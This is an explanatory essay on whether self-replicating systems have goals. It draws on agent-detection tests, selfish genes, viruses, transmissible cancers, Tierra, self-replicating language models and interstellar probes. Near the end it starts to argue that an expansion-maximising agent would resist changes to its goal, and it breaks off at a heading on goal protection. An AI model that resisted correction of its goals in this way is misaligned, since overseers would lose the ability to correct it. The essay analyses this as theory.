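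Orseau and colleagues tried their test on a triangle that moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Their device model reacted to what was in front of the triangle and to its last move. Their agent model headed for one of the balloons and sometimes made mistakes. The scores are negative logarithms of the probability that each model gave to the path, so a lower score means a better prediction:

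| What the triangle did | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turned whenever it faced a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Headed for the magenta balloon, then switched to the green one | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

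The straight path gives odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. Even the roundabout trip to the blue balloon suggests an agent, because the balloon was hard to reach and simple reactions would rarely lead there. Neither model predicted the random moves well, though the device model did slightly better.

The agent's score for the path with a switch comes from a model that allows goals to change, with a probability of 1/(*t* + 1) at step *t*. An agent model with a fixed goal scored 92.1, worse than the device's score. An assimilator that acquired a new goal in a merger could therefore look like a device to anyone who assumed goals never change.

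The list of possible goals matters too. The agent model allowed only for goals of reaching balloons, so it could not represent the wall-following triangle as wanting to avoid walls, though a person might describe it that way. Similarly, an observer who considered only the resource objective might mistakenly classify an entity that converted robots as a device, because it kept passing up asteroids.

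### Changing what actions do

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object in *Discovering Agents* that Orseau and colleagues' method considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size may block a pipe perfectly, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. The method also struggles with very simple choices, such as a single left-or-right decision, because no description in terms of a goal can be much shorter than the choice itself.

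"Discovering Agents" proposes that agents are systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. In its example, a mouse starts on the middle square of three and chooses to go left or right. The ground is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left with probability 0.3.

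Now the experimenter moves the cheese so that it is on the left nine times out of ten. If the mouse learns this and starts to choose left, the cheese was a reason for its choice. The mouse should also switch if the cheese stays put but the ice gets so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way.

The same method can distinguish the smell-following microbe from a planner. The experimenter moves the twenty hosts but keeps pumping their smell down the old route. A planner that discovers the change stops going that way, while the microbe carries on. The planner must have a chance to discover the move, because otherwise it would have no reason to change its route.

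Kenton and colleagues can also distinguish final goals from instrumental ones. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, it should stop caring how slippery the ice is, which shows that it valued its position only as a means. Similarly, we could ask what the Borg would do if absorbing people no longer brought the Borg closer to perfection. If they still changed their tactics whenever absorbing people became harder or easier, they would seem to value absorption for its own sake.

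But this method works only if the experimenter considers perfection as a possible goal. When a model leaves out what an agent really wants, the method may mistake a means to that goal for the goal itself. An experimenter who recorded only how many people the Borg absorbed could therefore conclude that absorption was their final goal, even if they absorbed people to reach perfection.

The method also has trouble counting agents. When a human and a robot share the same utility, it attributes all their decisions to one agent. It could likewise count a thousand independent copies as one agent if they all valued the same total, even if they were not one agent in any other sense.

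It is also hard to decide how much of a system's history to include when judging whether it is an agent. If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room got cold, so the thermostat by itself is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Grey goo with fixed reactions would be a similar case if engineers had chosen those reactions to make it spread.

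*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) gives a way to interpret a machine as solving a POMDP, a decision problem in which an agent cannot see the full state of the world. The interpretation must be consistent, but it does not depend on how the machine was created or whether it affects anything. Even a machine with no outputs can be interpreted as acting, so the approach would not by itself show that a spreader's goal made any difference to its spread.

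### Is there a fact to measure?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They mainly criticise a measure that Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed in 2024, which depends on how well one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it is optimising something.

Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's cases concern what a system can affect. If there is no cheese in a maze, a mouse that wants cheese does no better by searching than by wandering at random. If a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, every path is again equally good. MacDermott and colleagues have a rule that a system cannot be goal-directed towards something it cannot affect, but Rajcic and Søgaard reply that what counts as affecting it depends on how we set up the model. An expansion maximiser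 that had already absorbed everything within reach would pose a similar problem, because it might still want to spread but nothing it did would show this.

Other agents make the measurement harder. If two mice race for the same cheese and move at the same time, the best move for each depends on what the other will do. The amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. An assimilator's targets might run, bargain or fight back, so its situation would rarely be as simple as that of one mouse in a maze.

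A goal can also be described more or less finely. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just not to be hungry. We could divide each of the three expansion objectives further in the same way.

Looking inside a system may not show whether it has a goal or merely tends to spread. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then trained other programs to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The programs did no better than chance. This is limited evidence, since sorting points into two groups is very different from pursuing a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard also acknowledge that their choice of program may have caused the failure, although two different types failed.

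Research on mice has found that their brains track progress through a task, apparently without needing to represent the goal itself. A spreader that worked this way could pursue hosts flexibly without representing "more copies" as a goal. It would fall between a simple replicator and an agent that maximises expansion.

Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful heuristics, as long as we take them to show how well a model fits a system and not to reveal a hidden property of it. On this view, the odds of 729 to 1 compare two particular models, and that comparison can still be a good guide to what the spreader will do at the next fork. They also recommend simulations, in which researchers can watch whether a system persists under changing conditions without first having to assign it a goal.

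A simulation could at least distinguish between goals that would lead to different actions. Researchers could repeatedly have a spreader choose among the asteroid, the hurried copies and the foreign robots, while varying what each project would bring. If it always chose the project that brought the most tonnes, the resource objective would predict its choices best. But it might want those tonnes only until some date after the simulation ended.

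## Do genes, viruses and cancers have goals?

Genes, viruses and cancers can spread and take over other living things without having any goal. Biologists often describe them as wanting to spread, because natural selection produces behaviour that looks purposeful. This description can help predict what a gene or a virus will do, but it can also wrongly suggest that the behaviour is planned.

### Selfish genes

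In *The Extended Phenotype* (1982), the biologist Richard Dawkins distinguished replicators from vehicles. A replicator, such as a gene, copies itself or is copied by other machinery. A vehicle, such as a rabbit, is a larger unit that carries replicators and helps preserve them. A rabbit dies after a few years, but copies of its genes may survive in other rabbits for a million years.

A gene needs only a small advantage in copying to spread, and it doesn't have to represent anything. If one version of a gene leaves 1% more copies per generation than its rival for 1,000 generations, the ratio of its copies to its rival's grows by a factor of 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000.

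In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), Dawkins called genes selfish because of their effects, not their motives. By his definition, something is selfish if its behaviour improves its own chances of survival at the expense of another's. The philosopher Mary Midgley objected in 1979 that genes can no more be selfish than atoms can be jealous, and Dawkins replied that his definition had nothing to do with feelings. A selfish gene can also make an animal act unselfishly. For example, a gene that makes ground squirrels call out when they see a hawk may spread by saving relatives that carry it, even if the hawk catches the squirrel that called.

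Hamidi and Deacon give another reason not to treat a gene as an agent. DNA is inert until a cell reads it, so calling it "information" doesn't explain the system that reads it. They argue that self-maintaining systems came first and only later began storing instructions in molecules like DNA. If so, the cell around a gene carries out most of the activity that spreads it.

### Reasons that nobody represents

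A newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest, so its foster parents have only one chick to feed. The chick presumably has no idea why it does this. But there is a good reason for the behaviour, since chicks that pushed eggs out got more food and left more descendants. Dennett called a reason that exists without anybody representing it a "free-floating rationale".

Viruses can have free-floating rationales too. In 2017, Zohar Erez, Rotem Sorek and colleagues reported an example in a virus that infects bacteria. After entering a cell, the virus either multiplies and bursts the cell or lies dormant in its DNA. Infected cells release a small molecule, so a high concentration usually means that the virus has already killed many of the bacteria nearby. The virus then tends to go dormant, which makes sense when few cells are left to infect. But when the researchers added the molecule,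 the virus went dormant more often even though hosts were no scarcer. It was responding to the molecule, like the microbe that kept following the smell of hosts after an experimenter had moved them.

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith is wary of describing evolution in terms of agents and their agendas. In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), he compared selfish genes to the demons of older stories, since both are portrayed as hidden agents whose plans conflict with ours. He thought people find such stories compelling whether or not they are true. The stories also suggest that evolution must benefit some lasting thing, when it requires only that individuals vary, offspring resemble their parents, and some individuals leave more offspring because of how they differ. Dennett, who discussed the book in 2011, thought talk of agents was more useful than Godfrey-Smith did.

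One way to talk safely about the goals of genes, viruses and cancers is to translate each claim into one about which versions left more copies. "The gene wants to get into more sperm" can mean that versions of the gene that got into more sperm left more copies. "If we block that route, the gene will look for another" can be translated this way only if a version that uses another route already exists or arises by mutation. An expansion maximiser could look for another route without waiting for a mutation.

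### One aim, many parts

In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha argues that it makes sense to treat an organism as an agent only if its traits evolved to serve a common goal, a condition he calls unity of purpose. A bird's wings, eyes and nest-building all help it survive and reproduce, so we can sensibly ask what the bird is trying to achieve.

Conflict within an organism weakens the case for treating it as having a single goal. Some male mice carry a stretch of DNA that disables sperm that lack it, so 90% or more of their offspring inherit it instead of half. Mice that inherit it from both parents often die before birth, and the surviving males are sterile. A biologist who assumed that everything in a mouse served the mouse's reproduction could not explain this.

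On this account, an entity that has absorbed many others does not count as an agent just because its central planner has only one goal. Suppose an assimilator has absorbed 100 mining robots, and 30 of them keep diverting ore to stockpile nickel. The assimilator's goal of expanding explains what the other 70 do but not what those 30 do. If it had overwritten the goals of all 100, the number of robots it had absorbed would not affect whether it counted as an agent.

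An animal's cells mostly have the same genes because they descend from one fertilised egg, so they share an evolutionary interest in the animal's reproduction. Absorbed parts don't share ancestry in this way, so something else has to align them. Okasha's condition is about evolved traits, so it applies to a designed planner only by analogy, but it seems that the planner's parts would also need to be aligned.

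### Sea squirts that fuse

*Botryllus schlosseri* is a sea squirt that lives in colonies of small, genetically identical bodies with a shared blood supply. New bodies grow as buds and replace the old ones every week. When two colonies touch, their blood vessels join if the colonies share at least one version of a highly variable gene. Otherwise an inflammatory reaction keeps them apart.

After two colonies fuse, the stem cells that produce eggs and sperm can travel from one to the other. Sometimes one colony's stem cells end up producing all the eggs and sperm in both (Fentress and De Tomaso, 2023, *Increased collective migration correlates with germline stem cell competition*). This can last for years, even if a researcher cuts the colonies apart. Most other tissues stay where they were, so a colony can keep feeding its own body while producing only the other colony's eggs and sperm.

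Even brief contact can be enough for one colony to pass on another's genes. *Stem Cells and Innate Immunity in Aquatic Invertebrates* describes an experiment in which researchers joined colonies with different colour genes for a few days, separated them and bred from them. Some of the offspring had colours that could only have come from the former partner. Colonies kept producing such offspring over 15 rounds of budding, and a few produced no other kind.

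Fentress and De Tomaso fused each pair of colonies in three separate trials and identified the source of ten testes after at least six rounds of budding. One partner had taken over completely in 15% of the compatible pairs. In three pairs with a consistent winner, they compared how the stem cells moved through a porous filter towards a chemical that attracts them. More of the winners' cells got through in the same time, and they moved in larger clusters. The winners' cells were also slightly faster without the chemical. Inside living colonies, though, they had only a slight advantage in reaching the places where sex cells develop, so speed may be only part of the explanation.

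Stoner, Rinkevich and Weissman (1999) used genetic markers in *Heritable germ and somatic cell lineage competitions in chimeric colonial protochordates* and found that the results of this competition are repeatable and heritable, so a stem cell line can evolve to win. They thought this could explain why the gene that controls fusion is so variable, since that variability limits takeovers mostly to relatives.

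In some fusions, one colony's body breaks down and the other colony absorbs it. According to *Invertebrate Immunity, Natural Transplantation Immunity, Somatic and Germ Cell Parasitism*, the lost colony's germ cells quite often survive and take over the survivor's gonads, partly or completely. This makes it hard to say which colony absorbed the other. The survivor has all the tissue, so it has won by a resource objective, but if the takeover is complete, all the descendants come from the lost colony, which has won by a copy objective.

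A body like this also shows that parts can work together smoothly without sharing a purpose. The survivor's gut and heart evolved because they helped its ancestors reproduce. They still work well together, but now they support the reproduction of a different colony.

### A cancer that outlived its dog

The canine transmissible venereal tumour spreads when living cancer cells pass from one dog to another during mating. All the tumours descend from the cells of a single dog. *Mitochondrial genetic diversity, selection and recombination in a canine transmissible cancer* (Strakova, Ní Leathlobhair and colleagues, 2016) dated the tumour's origin to about 11,000 years ago, while later papers from the same group put it at several thousand years ago. The tumour now infects dogs in at least 90 countries, according to *A Sixth Modality of Infectious Disease*.

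The tumour's cells also occasionally absorb mitochondria from their host dog. Mitochondria supply cells with energy and have some DNA of their own. Taking them up may help the cancer survive, because harmful mutations build up in its old mitochondria. Strakova and colleagues studied 449 tumours and found that mutations that cut a mitochondrial protein short appeared at only about 19% of the rate expected if such mutations were harmless, so the tumours evidently do better with working mitochondria.

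A larger survey, Strakova, Nicholls and colleagues' *Recurrent horizontal transfer identifies mitochondrial positive selection in a transmissible cancer* (2020), suggests that many of the captures have an explanation other than the cancer taking spare parts from its hosts. It found 19 captures among 539 tumours, and 11 involved the same type of mitochondrial DNA. This type is fairly common in dogs, but not common enough to make 11 captures likely by chance. They were also recent. The captured DNA had gained an average of 0.59 new mutations, at a rate of about 0.0201 per year, which puts the captures about 29 years ago on average.

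The researchers found no sign that this DNA helped the tumours. Cancer cells with it did not divide faster or respond differently to chemotherapy, and its protein-coding genes were 39% less active on average. They think it probably replaced the tumour's own mitochondrial DNA by copying itself more readily inside the cell. They could not rule out that it enters tumours more easily or benefits them in some way they did not measure.

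If they are right, we could just as well say that the dog's mitochondria took over part of the tumour. The cancer would then be the victim rather than the conqueror, although the event is the same. Differences in copying explain the event without giving the cancer either role.

The tumour has absorbed DNA from a host's cell nucleus at least once. *Horizontal transfer of nuclear DNA in transmissible cancer* (Gori, Baez-Ortega and colleagues, 2025), a study of 47 dog tumours, reports a piece about 15 million letters long that came from a dog that lived about 2,000 years ago. A branch of the tumour in Nepal and India still carries it. The activity of the absorbed genes now resembles that of the tumour's own genes and differs from that of genes in the host cells in the tumour, but the piece seems to have made no lasting difference to how the tumour works.

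### Mitochondria against their hosts

Mitochondria descend from a free-living microbe that another cell absorbed more than a billion years ago. In most animals they keep only 37 genes, as *Dissecting the sequential evolution of a selfish mitochondrial genome in Caenorhabditis elegans* explains, and depend on the cell's nucleus for most of their proteins. The merger has lasted, but copies of mitochondrial DNA still compete inside each cell. A copy that multiplies faster can spread even if it harms the animal.

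*Friend turned foe* (Sequeira, O'Keefe and colleagues, 2024) measured this conflict in a small worm, *Caenorhabditis elegans*. Some of the worms' mitochondrial DNA had lost 1,034 letters, including parts of two genes for proteins. Worms with a mixture of this damaged DNA and normal DNA produced about 64% fewer offspring than healthy worms.

To see what happened inside the worms, the researchers started 15 lines from the offspring of a worm in which 34% of the mitochondrial DNA was damaged. They kept only one worm per line in each generation, so healthier worms had little chance to outbreed the others. The average share of damaged DNA rose to 56% after five generations and 77% after ten.

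The result was very different when affected worms competed with healthy ones. The researchers started six populations with 50 of each. The ratio of affected to healthy worms fell by about 41% per generation, which would leave about 1 affected worm for every 40 healthy ones after seven generations (0.59⁷ ≈ 1/40). By then, the researchers could find no affected worms in four of the populations. In populations that started with only affected worms, every worm tested still had some damaged DNA after 60 generations. The affected worms therefore declined because healthier worms outcompeted them, not because their descendants lost the damaged DNA.

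The same DNA spreads inside individual worms but disappears from populations of worms. Its rates of copying within worms and across the population explain both results. If we said that it wanted to spread, we would also have to explain why it behaved self-destructively.

Conflicts like this are common in plants. *Selfish Little Circles* links mitochondrial DNA to male sterility in over 150 species. *A battle for transmission* explains that such harm can spread because males do not usually pass on their mitochondria, so harming only males does not reduce the transmission of mitochondrial DNA.

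Cells have ways to limit the conflict, such as destroying faulty mitochondria and letting only a few copies of mitochondrial DNA into each egg. Keeping merged parts working toward the same goal therefore seems to take continued effort long after the merger. An assimilator with a single aim might have to keep checking its parts for as long as they could copy themselves.

### Goals on a smaller scale

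The biologist Michael Levin thinks cells, including cancer cells, have goals. In *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"* (2019), he measured agents by the size of the goals they can pursue. For Levin, a system has a goal if it works to reach or maintain some state and corrects for disturbances. A bacterium pursues conditions close to it in space and time. A salamander's cells can together pursue a much larger goal, because they regrow a lost leg and stop when it is complete.

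Cells coordinate such work partly through electrical signals. According to Levin, a cell that stops communicating with its neighbours can no longer pursue the body's goals and returns to smaller ones, such as feeding and dividing. On this view, a cancer cell is no more selfish than a healthy cell, but it has a smaller self and treats the rest of the body as its surroundings.

Levin has some experimental support. He and Brook Chernet reported in 2013 that tadpoles with cancer-causing genes developed fewer tumour-like growths when they changed the voltage across the cells' membranes. This suggests that electrical signals help to control growth. It does not show that the cells had a goal, because voltage could affect cell division even if nothing in the tadpole represented the body as a goal.

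Another objection is that Levin's definition is broad enough to include thermostats. Levin accepts this and treats the difference between thermostats and people as one of degree. But a definition that covers both thermostats and people doesn't help us distinguish a bare replicator from an expansion maximiser.

Tumours can also seem to pursue a goal when none of their cells has changed its behaviour. If a drug kills most of a tumour but a few cells happen to be resistant, those cells keep multiplying as they always have, and the tumour grows back. This looks as if the tumour found a way around the drug.

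Something can have an interest without having a goal, as a tree has an interest in rain but doesn't try to make it rain. *Why isn't sex optional?* describes the "genetic interest" of a stem cell lineage as effective immortality within its surroundings. Here, an interest is whatever would help the lineage to last, and it doesn't follow that the cells are trying to achieve it.

Even if Levin is right about cancer cells, their goals are small. A cell of the dog tumour might pursue food and a place to divide, but none of its goals would extend to the next dog. The tumour would have spread to 90 countries without any of its cells having that as a goal.

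### Why a planner might behave differently

We can't use the dog tumour's history to predict what an expansion maximiser would do. The tumour evolved by natural selection, which favours whatever has already left more copies, while a maximiser would plan, choosing actions by the results it expects.

If a planner whose goal was to copy itself took the place of the damaged worm DNA, it could work out that filling each worm with copies would leave it with fewer worms. It might then keep its share low while healthy worms competed with its hosts. It could also release a host for 50 generations if it expected to gain more from that host's descendants later. A replicator whose numbers fell for that long might die out before the gain arrived.

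A planner might not always be more restrained, though. If it knew that its hosts had no rivals, it might take over every host as fast as it could. Restraint doesn't prove planning either, since the virus that goes dormant when hosts are scarce also appears restrained. And a planner with a mistaken theory of worms could do worse than the DNA, which has no theory.

Animals that plan are not a close match either, because they have many drives besides reproduction. A planner that wanted only to spread might use a virus's methods if it thought they would work, and drop them as soon as it found something better.

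## Does a goal survive repeated copying?

A goal survives repeated copying if errors almost never change it, or if machines that lose it leave fewer copies than machines that keep it. A line of machines could spread for a very long time without meeting either condition, because it only has to keep whatever makes it spread, and that may not include a goal.

### The error threshold

In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how much inherited information natural selection can maintain when copying is imperfect. Suppose a sequence has *L* symbols, and copying garbles each symbol with probability *u*. The intact sequence leaves *s* times as many copies as any altered version, but only a fraction (1 − *u*)^*L* of its copies are free of errors. It therefore holds its place in the population only if

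*s*(1 − *u*)^*L* > 1

When *u* is small, taking logarithms turns this into a limit on length, approximately

*L* < ln(*s*)/*u*

With *s* = 10 and *u* = 0.001, the limit is about 2,300 symbols. With an advantage of 1% (*s* = 1.01), it falls to about 10. With no advantage (*s* = 1), the limit is zero because ln(1) = 0, so selection cannot protect even a single symbol.

Even below the limit, some copies contain errors. If we ignore the rare errors that restore the original, a sequence of 1,000 symbols with the same *s* and *u* would make up about 30% of the population, and one of 2,000 symbols only about 4%. A sequence of 2,400 symbols would disappear. Berger and Cerf (2024) describe such a population as a cloud of mutants centred on one sequence, and give a new proof of the threshold for this simple case, where one sequence has an advantage and all the others are equal. Altenberg's *How Much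 Information Can Natural Selection Maintain?* (2019) quotes Eigen and Peter Schuster's 1977 conclusion that beyond the limit the information "will disintegrate irreversibly".

The formula is less reliable when many different sequences work about equally well. This might be true of a stored goal, since "make more machines" and "build more machines" mean the same thing.

Suppose that a planner's tape uses 1,000 symbols to state its goal of making more machines, and that any error ruins the statement. At *u* = 0.001, only 37% of copies have the goal intact. For selection to maintain the goal, machines that have it must leave at least 2.7 times as many copies as machines that don't. This could easily happen if machines with a garbled goal sat idle. But if the rest of the tape made them mine, build and launch by routine, they would leave as many copies as the others, so the goal would drift even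 though the routine survived.

### What error correction buys

A line of machines can keep its goal without selection if it copies accurately enough. At an error rate of one in a million per symbol, a goal of 1,000 symbols has an even chance of staying unchanged through about 700 copyings.

One way to reach such low rates is to store the goal several times and correct each symbol by majority vote at every copying. If each of three versions has an independent 0.001 chance of being wrong at a given symbol, the chance that two or more are wrong is only about 3 × 0.001², or three in a million. The table shows how quickly further versions help:

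| Versions of the goal on the tape | Chance of error per symbol after the vote | Copyings before the goal has an even chance of having changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | Less than 1 |
| 3 | 3 in a million | 230 |
| 5 | 1 in 100 million | 69,000 |
| 7 | 3.5 in 100 billion | 20 million |

The Milky Way is roughly 100,000 light years across, so a line of machines that travelled 5 light years between copyings would cross it in about 20,000 copyings. With five versions, the goal would have about an 82% chance of arriving unchanged. This estimate assumes that errors occur independently and that the vote-counting machinery never fails. The machines would also have to devote tape and time to the extra versions, which they might not do unless they or their designer cared about keeping the goal.

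Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, points out that self-replicating space probes could deteriorate even if their software were copied perfectly, because slightly inaccurate tools build slightly worse tools. In his toy model, each probe works 95% as well as its parent. Replication slows as quality falls, and stops after 45 generations, when quality drops to 10%. If the stars are 5 light years apart, the probes never get beyond 225 light years. They cover the first 100 light years in 29,000 years and take another 114,000 years to cover the next 100.

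Kowald accepts that good enough engineering would prevent this deterioration. Living cells avoid it because their protein-building machinery is accurate enough for its error rate to stabilise. He expects probes to deteriorate anyway, because builders who live a few thousand years at most have little reason to build probes that work forever. An expansion maximiser would have a very good reason to build them. The toy model also makes all the probes in a generation equally bad, so there are no better ones for selection to favour. But Kowald's basic point holds that a line of probes could preserve its goal perfectly and still die out because its machinery had deteriorated.

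### RNA that only had to multiply

Selection can also remove information, and much faster than drift would. In *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967) tested what happens to a virus's RNA when it is selected only for how fast it multiplies. They put RNA from Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria, into a test tube with raw materials and the enzyme that copies it. They then made 74 transfers, each time moving a small sample to a fresh tube. They shortened the interval between transfers in stages from 20 minutes to 5, so molecules that took too long to copy were left behind.

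After the fourth transfer, the RNA could no longer produce infectious viruses. By the 74th, it had lost 83% of its length, from about 4,200 units to about 700 according to the Linda Hall Library. The enzyme now made RNA 2.6 times as fast by weight. Since each molecule was only 17% as long, it made about 15 times as many molecules in the same time (2.6/0.17 ≈ 15).

The full RNA includes instructions for the virus's coat and for part of the copying enzyme. The virus needs both inside a bacterium, but not in the tube, where the experimenters supplied the enzyme. Random fragments of the original could not complete the copying process, though, so the short version must have kept the parts that the enzyme needed.

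The extra length had no use in the tube and slowed copying. A goal could become a similar burden if a spreader's surroundings did most of the copying. The experiment does not show this happening, because the RNA had no goal to lose, but it does show that selection for fast copying can remove parts that earlier generations needed to spread.

### Parasites in Tierra

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) introduced Tierra, a simulated computer in which short programs compete for memory and processor time. Ray started it with one 80-instruction program that measured its own length, reserved space for a copy and wrote the copy there. The system occasionally flipped a bit at random, and when memory filled up, it deleted programs, mostly old or faulty ones.

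In Tierra, a single flipped bit could make a program treat its middle as its end and copy only its first 45 instructions, which left out the copying routine. The shortened copy could not reproduce alone, but Tierra allowed programs to run one another's instructions, so it used a neighbour's copying routine. In runs that favoured small programs, these parasites multiplied until hosts became scarce, then declined, and the hosts recovered.

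Some hosts evolved to exploit the parasites in turn. When a parasite ran such a host's copying routine, the routine kept control and replaced the parasite's record of its location and length with the host's, so the parasite's processor copied the host from then on. This closely resembles keeping the nickel-mining robot and overwriting its goal, although no program in Tierra had a goal.

Ray called these hosts hyper-parasites. They drove the parasites extinct, which left communities of close relatives. Some of the relatives shrank to 61 instructions by relying on a similar neighbour to pass control back to them, and could then reproduce only in groups. Cheats of 27 instructions later evolved, which sat between two neighbours and captured control as it passed. These programs exploited one another even though they all descended from the same ancestor.

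In two long runs, the whole community died soon after its most common programs had reached between 700 and 1,400 instructions. Ray usually set the error rate at about one flipped bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied and did not lower it as the programs grew, so by then each copy contained roughly one error on average. Ray suggested that the programs had "melted". This fits Eigen's threshold, because with an average of one error per copy, a program has to leave about 2.7 times as many copies as its mutants to avoid being replaced by them.

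### Language models that copy themselves

In the preprint *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) tested what happens to inherited text when no selection acts on it. A language model is a program that learns to predict text. Each of Hintze's tiny models had a genome, a string of text used twice, like von Neumann's tape. The computer ran the string as a program, which built a new model and trained it on that same string. The new model then generated a copy of the string, and any errors in the copy became mutations.

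Hintze started one population of 100 models with a deliberately poor copier, which made exact copies only 5.5% of the time. Each model had the same computing budget and used whatever remained after its own training to produce offspring. Models that copied more accurately left more working offspring, and over 16 generations the share of exact copies rose to 92%. Two mutations accounted for the rise, each of which joined two lines of settings and so disabled both. One made the model slightly larger, and the other made it learn faster.

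An earlier population had died out because Hintze chose parents only by how quickly they replicated, without considering whether their offspring worked. A mutant that barely trained its model replicated extremely quickly and supplied 99 of the 100 parents in generation 17. Its offspring could not replicate, and the population ended in generation 18. This could not have happened to the Qβ RNA, because a molecule that the enzyme could not copy would have left no copies for the next tube.

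Hintze also followed three single lines of descent, in which one child continued the line at each step:

- **A story.** The genome carried an abridged story by Ambrose Bierce, which the models copied but never used. Over 300 steps it shrank from 2,141 to 1,282 characters and lost its title and several words.
- **A hundred facts.** After 300 steps, 26 of the lines that stored them had changed, though the model could still answer 84 of the 100 questions. At that rate, a line would have an even chance of surviving about 690 steps.
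- **A table of moves.** This controlled a simple game of catching small blocks and avoiding large ones. Hintze selected for the score, which rose from 47.5% to 100% in 107 steps.

Even in the game-playing line, parts of the genome that did not affect the score got worse. One early error doubled the computation needed to make a copy in most of its descendants, and it persisted because the extra computation did not affect the score.

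The sentence "spread as far as possible" would presumably decay as the story did if a machine merely stored it. But selection could preserve the sentence if it determined what the machine did, as the table of moves determined play.

Digital machines can take the easier option of copying files exactly. Hintze points out that a language model that does this cannot evolve, because selection needs differences between copies. In another experiment, models passed on their internal settings directly, and their copying program added small random changes. At the highest mutation rate, most of the 100 populations died out, but 12 stopped mutating altogether because a mutation had turned the line that made the random changes into a comment, which the computer ignored. These programs took over because none of their offspring had new, fatal errors.

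A goal in a population like this would never drift. It would also keep any initial mistake unless the machines could find and correct it some other way.

Hintze's models were very small, with about 10,000 to 1.2 million adjustable numbers, and an outside system ran all the training and copying. The results for the story, the facts and the game each come from one line of descent, so chance may have affected the details. An AI system, Claude Opus 5.5, wrote the first genomes and ran the experiments, and Hintze checked its work. Hintze also tried a larger model, with 600 million adjustable numbers, which generated text to teach its child. The child learned to copy the genome almost exactly, but on tests of knowledge and reasoning it scored only about a third as far above guessing as its parent did. If a goal were spread through everything a model had learned, teaching might pass it on just as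 incompletely. But none of these models had a goal, so the comparison is only an analogy.

### Copies that turn on one another

Carl Sagan and William Newman suggested in 1983 that civilisations might refuse to build self-replicating probes because copying errors could have terrible consequences, such as probes that turned a whole species and its technology into more probes. The engineer Alex Ellery would instead limit how many times a line of machines can replicate, according to Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe, we Should Figure out how to Turn Them off Again*.

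Selection would work against a limit on the number of generations. Suppose every machine makes two copies, and the line has to stop after 30 generations. By then the machines have made about 2 billion copies. If an error breaks the limit without breaking the machine in one copy per million, about 2,000 copies lose the limit and keep multiplying after the others stop.

Mutant probes might also find that other probes are a better source of parts than asteroids are. Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, modelled this with equations that biologists use for animals. Let *R* be the number of prey probes at a star and *P* the number of predators, both in thousands:

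d*R*/d*t* = *bR*(1 − *R*/*K*) − *aRP*

d*P*/d*t* = *cRP* − *mP*

Here *b* is how fast prey multiply when they have plenty of material, and *K* is the number of prey the star's resources can support. Predators destroy prey at a rate set by *a*, multiply at a rate set by *c*, and die at rate *m*. When the predators' numbers are steady, the second equation gives *R* = *m*/*c*, which does not depend on how fast the prey multiply.

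In one of Forgan's examples, *m* and *c* are both 1, so the star ends up with 1,000 prey, although it could support 20,000. With *b* = 0.6 and *a* = 1.333, there are about 430 predators. Forgan then linked 500 stars and let both kinds of probe travel between them. The populations sometimes settled and sometimes kept rising and falling, but prey survived in large numbers. Nobody knows the real values of these parameters, and in other versions of the model the mutants replace the original probes completely. Either way, the galaxy fills with probes. If a civilisation had sent the first ones to explore, the predators might keep spreading even though they no longer had the goal of exploring.

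Copies can come into conflict without any mutation. Suppose every machine has the same goal on its tape, "increase the matter under my control". In each machine, "my" refers to that machine, so an exact copy of the words produces a different goal. Two machines at the same asteroid would each try to control its matter, and each could also gain several tonnes of refined metal by absorbing the other.

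This problem disappears if the resource objective counts all the matter the family controls. A goal-sharing objective also avoids it, at least partly. If two machines both aim to maximize the number of systems that share their goal, dismantling one of them helps only if its parts are enough to build two replacements.

### Spreading without wanting to

Selection depends on how many copies each machine leaves, so it preserves a goal of spreading only where the goal changes that number. Suppose a spreader's hosts keep inventing new defences, and planners that want to spread find ways around them, leaving three copies for every one left by machines with fixed reactions. At an error rate of 0.001 per symbol, selection could then maintain a goal of up to about ln(3)/0.001, or 1,100, symbols.

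Now suppose the machines reach a region with no hosts, only asteroids that never resist. Fixed reactions work just as well there, so planning no longer gives an advantage and the goal starts to drift. If planning also uses energy, and planners leave 5% fewer copies as a result, selection removes whatever makes them plan. After enough generations, the machines may no longer have the goal of expanding, even though they spread as fast as before.

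The machines could also keep planning but end up with a different goal. A machine whose final goal is to stockpile nickel might build more machines to collect more of it. If it spread as fast as a machine whose only goal was to spread, copying errors could turn one goal into the other without reducing the number of copies. The change might have no visible effect until the nickel ran out. Machines with the nickel goal would then have no reason to expand, and selection would favour the original goal again, if any machine still had it.

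## Would the agent protect its goal from change?

An expansion maximiser would usually resist a change to its goal, because it would expect to spread less afterwards. It can choose whether to rewrite itself or let somebody else do so, though it has no such choice about accidental copying errors. It would accept a change that made it spread more, but whether such changes exist depends on what counts as spreading under its goal.

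### The argument for protecting a goal
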